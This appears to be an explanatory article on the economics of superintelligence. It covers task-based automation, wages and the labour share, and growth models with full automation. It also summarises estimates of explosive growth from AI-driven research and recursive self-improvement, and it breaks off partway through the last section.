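# The economics of superintelligence: growth, wages, human bargaining power and the incentive to deploy AI unsafely

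## Tasks, wages and growth: the basic ideas

The economics of superintelligence is the study of what happens to production, pay, ownership and political leverage when artificial intelligence (AI) can do most or all of the work that people now do. Economists have had theories of growth for generations, and models of machines replacing workers go back at least to the 1990s, but the idea that machines could take over all work is new. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, held a conference on that idea at Stanford. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked each contributor to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic. It means millions of AI systems that match or beat the brightest people in nearly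 every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

Nobody has observed an economy with superintelligence, so most claims about it rest on theory, in which an economist writes down how firms combine people and machines and derives what follows. Some rest on simulations, which run those equations forward using numbers from past data. A few rest on data about jobs and pay since AI came into wide use. A theorem must be true if its assumptions are, and most of the disagreement in this field is about the assumptions.

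### Output as a bundle of tasks

Growing wheat means tilling, sowing, threshing, carting and selling. Economists treat the output of a farm, or of a whole country, as the result of many such tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that one combine harvester replaces dozens of people threshing by hand, and that software does much of what typists and travel agents once did. In their model the tasks stay fixed while the methods change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

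A firm gives each task to the worker or machine that does it more cheaply. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, or $3 an invoice. A machine that rents for $20 an hour and processes four costs $5 an invoice, so the clerk keeps the work. If the machine improves to eight invoices an hour, its cost falls to $2.50 an invoice and the firm switches. In these models, automation means that switch. Higher pay can also cause it. At $60 an hour, the clerk would cost $6 an invoice and lose the task even to the slower machine.

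If the machine improves gradually, the firm switches to it when the machine and the person both cost $3, so the switch saves nothing at first. Jones and Tonetti prove the general version of this. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would.

A job usually includes several tasks. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that radiologists do more than read scans. A machine that reads scans well can therefore leave them with plenty to do. A job disappears only when machines do all of its tasks, or so many that the rest no longer fill a working day.

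### What sets a wage, and what the labour share is

A bakery decides how many hours of work to buy each day. The first hours add a lot of bread, and later ones add less because the ovens are already full. The owner keeps hiring as long as another hour adds more to sales than it costs, and stops when the two are equal. Economists call what the last hour adds the marginal product of labour. In a competitive market, the wage settles at this level. If the bakery pays less, a rival can profit by hiring its workers away, and if it pays more, it does better by cutting hours. Land, machines and compute (the stock of computing power that runs AI) earn their marginal products in the same way.

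So a wage depends on how scarce labor is and what workers have to work with, and only indirectly on how useful work is overall. A second oven raises the baker's marginal product, while a machine that bakes unattended can lower it. This assumes that employers compete for workers and that workers can hold out for what the last hour of work adds. That is a reasonable first approximation today, but a much weaker one in an economy that needs little human labor.

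The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Owners of machines, buildings, land and other assets receive the rest. Jones and Tonetti put the labour share in American private business at 65 percent on average from 1950 to 2023. It varies by industry, with about 80 percent in retail and 43 percent in agriculture over similar or shorter periods.

Wages and the labour share are easy to confuse, and one identity keeps them apart:

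average hourly wage = labour share × output per hour of human work

The real wage, meaning what an hour's pay buys, is what matters to a worker. It equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If output per hour triples while the labour share halves, the wage rises by half. If output per hour doubles while the share falls to a fifth of its old level, the wage falls by 60 percent. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, conclude that full automation would almost certainly reduce the labour share but could raise or lower wages.

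### How easily one input replaces another

Much of the argument about AI and growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. When the elasticity is 1, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of an input cuts its relative use by about 10 percent, so each input keeps the same share of total spending.

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, firms can't easily replace one input with the other. If wheels become almost free, a bicycle maker still buys two for every frame, so wheels become a tiny share of its costs and frames limit how many bicycles it can make. When the elasticity is above 1, firms can readily switch between inputs. If margarine halves in price, a bakery that can use either fat will switch most of its recipes from butter to margarine, and margarine will take up a larger share of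 its spending.

Computers look more like a complement to other inputs than a substitute for them. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share fell because the price of computing dropped faster than its use grew.

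Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole are also below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite studies with values from about 0.3 to 0.7, and use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks in their own work. But they assume that a machine can completely replace a person within a single task. Automation therefore makes capital and labour easier to substitute across the economy, even if the elasticity between tasks stays the same. The past estimates may not apply to AI, because economists made them with data on machines that could do only some tasks. Trammell and Korinek use the term "transformative AI" only for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that accumulating capital can drive growth by itself.

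### Why growth has stayed near 2 percent

Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. At that rate, income grows nearly twentyfold in 150 years. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified steady growth and a roughly constant labour's share of income as basic regularities of industrial economies. Trammell and Korinek treat these two "Kaldor facts" as the pattern that advanced AI might break.

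Building more machines cannot account for the 2 percent. A second computer helps a worker much less than the first did. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it happens because the number of workers does not rise along with the number of machines. If capital earns 35 percent of income, the simplest textbook formula implies that doubling the number of machines raises output by about 27 percent but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines. At a constant saving rate, all investment eventually goes to replacements, and the number of machines stops growing.

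Lasting growth has to come from something without that limit. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) follows the economist Paul Romer in attributing it to ideas. A million workers need a million computers, but any number of people can use the same algorithm or vaccine design at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and people have to find them.

Researchers also have to work harder for each new idea. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from the 1970s through the 2010s, but Jones reports that by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the 1970s. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged. Because research has diminishing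 returns, steady growth requires a steadily growing research effort, and as long as people do the research, the number of people available limits that effort.

Jones's breakdown of the 2 percent growth since the 1950s attributes most of it to sources that must run out. Capital contributed nothing extra because it grew only in step with output. Rising schooling added 0.5 percentage points, and a larger share of people in work added 0.2. Productivity supplied the other 1.3 points, of which 0.7 came from devoting more of the economy to research, 0.3 from putting people and resources to better use, and 0.3 from population growth. Only population growth can continue indefinitely, and birth rates in rich countries are already too low to sustain it. Jones warns that the split is rough, particularly for research. Still, it suggests that the straight line on the chart came mostly from temporary boosts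 that happened to follow one another.

Jones takes seriously the possibility that each great invention kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a few more decades. But Trammell and Korinek note that world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, so a steady rate is a recent pattern. We cannot tell from the historical record which reading is right for AI, because no earlier machine removed either of the two human limits. Machines that do all of production would let capital grow without running short of workers, and machines that do research would let the search for ideas expand without more people.

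### The arithmetic of growth rates

Small differences in growth rates become large differences in income over time. At low rates, the number of years an economy takes to double is about 70 divided by its percentage growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in 15 years grows at 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
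|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

People close to the AI industry talk about growth rates in the lower half of this table and beyond. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a short OODA Loop notice of an essay, lists Amodei's 10 to 15 percent, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's "30%/year and beyond", and an Anthropic researcher's talk of whole economic doublings, which the notice takes to mean 100 percent a year. The essay itself argues that such rates are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

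A technology can raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. If it makes the economy 20 percent larger over ten years and then has no further effect, it adds about 1.8 points to annual growth during that decade, after which growth returns to its old rate. This temporary rise is easy to mistake for a permanent one. In explosive growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling of output takes less time than the last. Some writers use the term more loosely for any very high growth rate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, set the threshold at 30 percent a year.

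### What economists mean by AGI and superintelligence

The most useful definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for economics comes from *We Won't be Missed* (2025) by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. The paper gives every kind of work a compute requirement, the amount of computing needed to reproduce what a person does in an hour. If nobody knows how to make a machine do the work, the requirement is infinite. AGI arrives when the requirement is finite for every kind of economically valuable work. AGI in this sense means knowing how to do all such work with compute, whether or not there is enough compute to do it.

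The gap between the two could be large. Restrepo cites estimates, now a few years old, of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computing capacity, and of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does, that capacity would replace between a thousand and a hundred thousand people. Capacity has been growing fast, and an AI might need far less computing than a brain for many tasks. But a world with AGI could still leave most work to people because they are cheaper. Restrepo's long-run results, including the one that ties wages to the cost of the compute that could replace a worker, also require the second condition, that compute keeps growing without limit.

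The definition covers physical work, assuming that computers can control the necessary machinery. It also covers a therapist's empathy. Restrepo supposes that enough compute could make up for any human quality a machine lacks, so replacing "the human touch" may be expensive but is never impossible. That is a strong assumption, and it fails when a buyer wants a human performer for its own sake. Trammell and Korinek define AGI more narrowly, as the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Under their definition, AGI could exist while plumbers were still in short supply.

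Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Most economic models have little room for the difference between matching people and far exceeding them, though one would expect it to matter a great deal. In a task model, an AI that writes contracts a hundred times better than a lawyer enters as one that needs much less compute per contract. In a model of research, superhuman ability enters as higher productivity on the research tasks that AI performs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; a different economist from Charles Jones) models research using that productivity, the share of tasks AI covers and the strength of the bottlenecks among them. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, he finds that broad coverage of tasks matters more than superintelligence in a narrow set.

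This is a limitation, because a discovery that no number of people could make is not a cheaper version of human work, and nor is an ability to outmanoeuvre governments. Restrepo also assumes that the compute needed for each type of work settles at a final value above zero, which rules out an AI that keeps improving its own efficiency forever. In a footnote, he describes superintelligence as AGI that improves itself recursively, a case he leaves out of his model. Much of what economists have worked out about superintelligence is therefore about AGI with a great deal of compute.

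### The questions in order

The first questions are about growth. How fast could an economy grow if machines did all the work of production, and how much faster if they also did the research? How much would tasks that resist automation slow it down? The next questions are about pay. What happens to wages during automation, what do scenarios to 2030 and the first labour-market data suggest, and what is an hour of human work worth once AI can do every job? The answers depend partly on whether buyers will still want things that people make, and on who owns the income that no longer goes to wages. What bargaining power would people keep if withholding their labour were no longer a threat? The last two questions connect these gains to safety. How much risk of catastrophe could faster growth justify, and why might competition lead developers to deploy AI before it is safe, even when they would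 all be better off waiting?

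## Growth when machines can do all the work of production

A factory that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than double the output, because there aren't enough people to run them. If the owner builds a second factory and hires a second crew, output doubles. Economists call this constant returns to scale. A country can't easily grow this way while production needs people, because it can't double its workforce at will. Once machines can do all the work, firms can double output by doubling their machines.

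### Why output becomes proportional to capital

Let K be the value of all machines, counting both the tools and the machines that do what people used to do. Doubling K doubles tools and crew together, so output Y doubles too:

Y = A K

A is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. People can still work, but their number is fixed, so their contribution shrinks beside K. Suppose households save and invest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year. Then:

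yearly change in K = s A K − d K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth rate = s A − d

Output per machine stays at A instead of falling as the number of machines, K, increases. The economy can therefore keep growing by building more machines, even if nobody invents anything.

Suppose an economy has $100 of machines, A = 1/3, a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent. In a year the machines produce $33.30, of which $8.30 goes into new machines, while $5 worth of old ones wear out. The stock of machines grows to $103.30, or by about 3.3 percent. If A = 1, the same machines produce $100 and $25 goes into new ones, so after the same $5 of wear the stock grows by 20 percent. The first economy doubles in 21 years and the second in less than four.

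So an economy can escape diminishing returns completely and still grow no faster than the world does now. Everything turns on A.

### The price of a machine worker

A depends mostly on the cost of building and running a machine that does one person's work. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives a formula for A in the United States, using 2019 figures of $70 trillion of capital, $20 trillion of output and 180 million workers. It assumes that 70 percent of income pays for labour. The economy then grows fastest if 70 percent of investment goes into machine workers and the rest into the tools they use. With that split, A is about 1,262/c^0.7, where c is the cost of a machine worker in dollars. A tenfold fall in that cost therefore raises A about fivefold.

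| Cost of one machine worker | A | Growth per year (25% saving, 5% depreciation) |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5% |
| $130,000 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| $27,000 | 1.0 | 20% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is $15,000, the 2023 price of enough AI hardware to match the computing of a human brain, which they estimate at 10^15 operations a second. At that price, growth reaches 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, as many Western countries have done.

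The growth rate depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^16 operations a second, the bottom of the range that Restrepo cites, a machine worker costs $150,000 and growth is slower than the world's recent average. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that figure and 2023 prices. But the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years, so it falls tenfold in roughly eight years, and better software could lower the cost of a machine worker further.

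Their $15,000 cost per machine worker also excludes a robot body, and they put a modern industrial welding robot at about $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, the cost would rise to $115,000 and growth would drop from 33 percent to about 4 percent. This is a pessimistic case, because many jobs need no robot, a robot can work nights, and mass production should make robots cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat depreciation as negligible, but computer chips may need replacing within a few years. If 30 percent of the stock wore out each year, the economy would have to save about 40 percent of output to reach the threshold, a rate that some East Asian countries have achieved.

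A machine worker can also be cheap enough to replace people but too expensive to bring rapid growth. In 2019, the average American worker earned about $78,000 a year. Firms would pay $130,000 for a machine that did the same job for several years, but at that price economic growth would settle at 3.3 percent.

### What the wider theory agrees on

Trammell and Korinek collect the main models of this kind in one framework. Their simplest version keeps human work in the equation as a separate term, with each of L people producing B:

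Y = A K + B L

Suppose people produce 60 percent of output at the start and capital, K, then grows by 20 percent a year. Labour's share falls to about 19 percent after ten years and 4 percent after twenty, even though wages haven't changed. The growth of K both lowers labour's share and speeds up output growth, so the two occur together in nearly every model reviewed.

Growth also speeds up if technology improves A. If A starts at 1/3 and increases by 2 percent a year, growth rises from 3.3 percent to 11.7 percent in 35 years. Firms would have good reason to improve A, since labour would no longer be the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, even if people save less as they grow richer.

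They do find one case in which growth is fast and labour keeps its share of income. Machines build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires people, who always receive the same share of the income from those goods. If capital grows at 20 percent and earns 35 percent of the income from consumer goods, consumption grows at 7 percent. But this result requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1, and they set it aside as an edge case.

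Wages are much harder to predict. If machines are even slightly different from people, adding many machines makes human work relatively scarce and raises the average wage, much as immigrants with different skills can raise the total pay of existing workers. If machines are perfect substitutes, the wage stays at B. The wage can also fall if some capital works alone as robots and the rest serves as equipment for human workers. When robots improve, investors move money out of equipment, and each worker has less to work with. If equipment earns 35 percent of income in the human sector, doubling the robots' efficiency cuts the wage by about 31 percent, unless human productivity rises in the meantime. Nobody can yet say which case will apply, because that depends on which kinds of technology firms choose to develop.

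As long as someone can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed price, however high, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Trammell and Korinek infer that full automation will probably come at some point, whether or not it is close.

### The case for growth ten times faster

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two arguments besides the growing stock of machine workers. Machines could do research, which would raise A as well as K. Automating most tasks within a few years could also cause a one-off jump in output big enough to count as explosive growth while it lasted, even if people still did some essential tasks. They then weigh nine objections and estimate the probability that each alone would prevent 30 percent growth.

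| Objection | Their main reply | Odds that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | The gains are too large for governments to keep strict limits worldwide for decades | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks to be automated release the most output | 10–33% |
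| AI does not reliably do what people intend | It would have to leave something like a quarter of tasks to people | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors were small and did not lean one way | 10–33% |
| Research turns out harder than expected | More machine workers would be enough | 1–10% |
| Buyers insist on human providers | Too few tasks depend on this | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them made labour something investors could multiply | 1–10% |
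| Physical laws set a ceiling | The economy is still far below it | 1–10% |

As a precedent for regulation, they cite Britain, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s. Smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had given up the policy by the 1840s. They expect controls on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it.

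Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives in that time, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They based these figures on judgement rather than a model. If the nine objections were independent, the odds in the table would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance that none of them holds. They argue that the objections are correlated, because several depend on the same elasticity of substitution and all weaken if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems. That is reasonable, but it means that a good part of their conclusion depends on a correlation they do not estimate.

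### GATE, a simulation of the path

These calculations describe an economy that has already automated everything. To study the years before that, Epoch AI built a simulation called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). It has three linked parts. The first turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into automation. Training larger models widens the range of tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running them determines how many "digital workers" do those tasks. The third combines digital workers, people, machines and natural resources into output, part of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise the value of a representative household's consumption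 over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, world growth passes 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth reaches 30 percent a year when 50 to 70 percent of tasks are automated. The default run also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible".

One version of the model adds three frictions meant to slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose a task never move to another. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

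Some of this follows from the model's assumptions. In *GATE* (2025), the notice released with the model, Epoch AI acknowledges that software in the model replaces people in every task without needing robots. Enough compute eventually automates any task. The planner also has no rivals and, in the default version, knows in advance what AI will be able to do. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use, so the tasks that people still do hold output back less. Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter settings rarely prevented a large acceleration. But the economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objects to fixing the elasticity. AI that helps experienced staff today may supervise or replace them later, and he thinks that allowing for such changes could significantly alter the predictions.

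Other omissions lead the model to understate growth. It has no technological progress outside AI, so once machines can do everything, the growth rate levels off, as it does in Y = AK when A stops rising.

The best test of the model is its investment figure, which can be compared with actual spending. The model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while the largest project announced at the time, OpenAI's Stargate, was worth $500 billion. The model's figure is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let the owners of AI collect much of it. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, though they acknowledge that investors may see something the model lacks. Adding the frictions for research and uncertainty lowers the figure only to 15 percent of world output.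 Because the model's figure is so far from actual investment, the model is a poor guide to the growth rate in any given year. Epoch AI advises users not to treat the results as its forecasts and to trust the broad patterns more than the numbers.

### Energy, land, minerals and building time

Humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, according to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite. If energy use rose by 20 percent a year, it would equal 1 percent of that sunlight in about 21 years and all of it in about 47. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the built-up area also grew by 20 percent a year, it would cover all habitable land in 23 years. Growth at this rate could therefore last for decades but not centuries, unless each dollar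 of output came to need much less energy and land.

Minerals look like less of a problem. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so mining companies can extract more of them given enough energy. Natural resources as a whole earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not clearly rising.

Trammell and Korinek use the 5 percent share of income to estimate how much a fixed factor such as land would slow growth. In their model, growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the fixed factor's share of income. Progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of 20 percent, against about 1.5 percent when labour is the input that can't expand. But this assumes that the share stays at 5 percent as machines multiply. If machines could not make up for scarce land or energy, the share would climb towards 100 percent and growth would stall. Studies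 of energy find that firms can do little to replace it in the short run and much more over longer periods, so shortages are likely to slow growth most early on.

Building takes time as well. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment catch up gradually with desired investment, and they conclude that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. Their equations suggest a bigger effect. An economy that would grow at 30 percent without delays grows at 25 percent if investment needs six months to close half the gap, 19 percent if it needs two years, and 15 percent if it needs five. With a two-year lag, A would have to be almost twice as high to bring growth back to 30 percent. Power stations and chip factories are obvious places for such lags, and GATE's builders list electricity supply and chip-making capacity among the limits that their model does not fully capture. China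 is the best precedent for building fast. It has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, and even its peak of about 15 percent is only half of what explosive growth requires.

Full automation would still require robots, and a few writers have estimated how quickly they could multiply. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do all cognitive work could also design and run the machinery for physical work. Using the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, the essay estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. In the Y = A K formula, with 5 percent depreciation, that takes an A of about 1 if the economy reinvests everything it makes, and about 4 if it reinvests a quarter. For a given A, an economy that consumed much of its output would grow far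 more slowly than one that reinvested all of it.

The first gains might not need robots. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, organisations running three times as well, and twice as many people in manual jobs. Autonomous factories would follow, with robots building more robots. They call this a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

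## Growth when AI does the research

In Y = A K, the growth rate levels off once A stops rising. Research raises A, and because people have always done that research, their number has limited its pace. If AI did it, the supply of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips, or faster if the software improved too. Whether growth then accelerates depends on whether the number of AI researchers rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

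### The ideas equation

Charles Jones put this race into an equation in 1995, and most of the field still uses some version of it. Let Z be the level of technology, R the research effort and c a constant:

growth rate of Z = c × R / Z^β

The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology doubles the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same percentage rate, and if β is 2, each doubling quadruples that effort.

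Chips have a low β. The number of researchers needed for each doubling of transistors rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, or about 16 percent per doubling, which gives a β of about 0.2. For the economy as a whole, β looks much higher. The equation implies that the growth rate of technology settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. Jones credits population growth with 0.3 points of American growth, so if the population grew by about 1 percent a year, β must be about 3. At that β, each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard.

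### When better software means more researchers

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let Z now stand for the efficiency of that software. If Z doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in step with Z:

growth rate of Z = c × Z / Z^β = c × Z^(1−β)

When β is below 1, each doubling of Z doubles the research effort but less than doubles the effort needed to maintain the same growth rate, so growth speeds up. When β is above 1, the effort needed more than doubles, so growth slows down. Many writers instead use r, the returns to research, which equals 1/β in this equation. This is the number of times the software doubles when total research effort to date doubles, and growth accelerates if r is above 1.

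Take one case on each side of the threshold, and suppose that the first doubling takes a year in both.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 17 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| Time to improve about a thousandfold | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |

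The software improves a thousandfold either way. Below the threshold, though, it takes a quarter of a century, and the pace keeps falling.

Human population growth has accelerated in a similar way. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the Common Era, and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960 (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). More people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm.

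For software, the estimates of r they collect fall on both sides of 1. The estimates are about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. After adjusting for gains in capability as well as efficiency, and for limited computing power to run experiments, their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They conclude that the odds of software alone sustaining an acceleration are about even. That seems a fair reading, but the estimate is very imprecise, since the whole difference between the two columns above lies well inside the range of 0.4 to 3.6.

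They are more confident about hardware. Past chip research suggests an r of about 5, in line with a β of 0.2. They lower it to about 3 to count only the human thinking in that research, which they take to be 60 percent of the effort, then double it to about 6 because better chips also make AI more capable. They settle on about 4 because the easy improvements are running out. They put the odds that AI-designed chips would sustain an acceleration at about 65 percent, and the odds for robots that build chip factories at about 80 percent. If software, chip design and chip production all reinforce one another, they put the odds at about 90 percent. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and they come from what they call a rough research note. Any acceleration would also be temporary, since r must eventually fall below 1 as technology nears physical limits.

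### How growth could become infinite on paper

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes two kinds of singularity that such equations allow. In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit but income is finite at every date, as in an economy with Y = A K in which A improves by 2 percent a year. In a Type II singularity, income would reach infinity by a particular date. The column for β = 0.8 is an example, because its ever-shorter doublings add up to less than eight years. Nothing physical can become infinite, so some limit missing from the equations must take hold before that date.

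Their model can also reach a Type II singularity while people still do some of the work. Suppose machines do a fixed share α of production and a fixed share κ of research, and households invest part of their income in more machines. If better technology raises output one for one, income explodes when:

κ / (1 − α) > β

If machines do 35 percent of production and all of research, the left side is 1.54, so growth explodes for any β below that. This limit is looser than the software threshold of 1 because higher output now pays for more machines to do research. If machines do only half of research, the limit falls to 0.77. With the economy-wide β of about 3, fully automated research makes growth explode only if machines also do more than two-thirds of production.

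The weak point is the fixed shares, which assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between machine and human work. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks people still do limit growth, and the explosion can stall unless automation is complete.

### A network of research fields

Davidson and his co-authors say in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary in World Commerce Review, that recent developments in AI allow a richer picture than the single equation of Aghion, Jones and Jones. One is the discovery of scaling laws, which show that more training compute improves AI by a predictable amount. Another is the investment that followed, with the world's stock of AI compute doubling every seven months since 2022.

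Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present their full model in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The model treats research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software gives chip designers more capable AI assistants, and better chips let software researchers run more of them.

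Two fields that speed up each other's research can produce an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the rate of software discoveries by 0.7 percent and the rate of chip discoveries by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips raises chip discoveries by 0.7 percent and software discoveries by 0.4 percent. To keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate, discoveries must increase as fast as the technology itself. If only software improves by 1 percent, software discoveries rise by just 0.7 percent, so its growth slows. If both fields improve by 1 percent, discoveries in each rise by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates.

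There is also an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises output and higher output pays for more chips, laboratories and researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the effects of each sector on every other into a table and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the feedback, including indirect effects. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue exceeds 1. Diminishing returns in each field lower it, while automation raises it by making a sector's discoveries depend more on AI and less on the fixed number of people.

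In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

This result depends on several assumptions. The simulation starts from fully automated software research, so the six years don't indicate when, or whether, developers will get there. The calibration also assumes that recent trends, which people produced while budgets were rising steeply, are a good guide to research by machines.

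The 5 percent is the most surprising ingredient, and its effect depends on how easily one research task can replace another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, a millionfold increase in AI labour on 5 percent of a field's research doubles the field's total effort. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, the AI only frees people to do the other 95 percent, which raises total effort by about 5 percent however abundant the AI becomes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the share of automated tasks rises fast enough. The result then depends on how fast the hardest tasks in chip design, energy or robotics could be automated, which we can't infer from trends in software.

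The economic loop is also slow because factories and power stations take years to build. An explosion within six years would therefore have to come mostly from better software and better use of existing chips.

### Why Restrepo gets no explosion

Restrepo extends his model to science with the same ideas equation and reaches a calmer conclusion. He assumes that AI can do every scientific task for a finite amount of compute, and that the economy's compute grows at a steady rate. Technology then rises by 1/β percent for every 1 percent of extra compute. Output is proportional to technology multiplied by the compute used in production, so the two effects add up:

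growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows at 30 percent a year, about its pace from 1980 to 2007 on the figures Restrepo cites, output grows at 30 percent without AI research. With AI research, it grows at 40 percent if β is 3 and at 60 percent if β is 1. A shrinking population would not slow this growth. Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, because that would require compute to explode too.

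His model also gives the best division of compute between science and production. If households discount the future by 2 percent a year, the value of extra consumption declines in a commonly assumed way, compute grows by 30 percent and β is 3, about 24 percent of compute should go to science in the long run. With a β of 1, the share doubles to 48 percent. The share should be higher at first if the economy starts behind what its research capacity could achieve.

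Restrepo differs from Davidson's group more in what he holds fixed than in the mathematics. His model shuts off both feedback loops. The compute needed for each task settles at a final value, so better software cannot keep multiplying the number of AI researchers, and compute grows at a rate he assumes, so higher output never buys more chips. If a constant share of output went into new compute instead, compute growth would speed up as technology improved, and his equations would give a Type II singularity for any β. His result is therefore best read as a conditional claim that if the supply of chips and energy can't keep accelerating, neither can the economy, however good AI becomes at science. Growth of 40 percent a year is still well above Open Philanthropy's threshold for explosive growth.

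### Are the loops strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the software loop has become. Nine economists wrote it, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from ordinary feedback to AI that builds its successors unaided. They ask more narrowly whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of compute.

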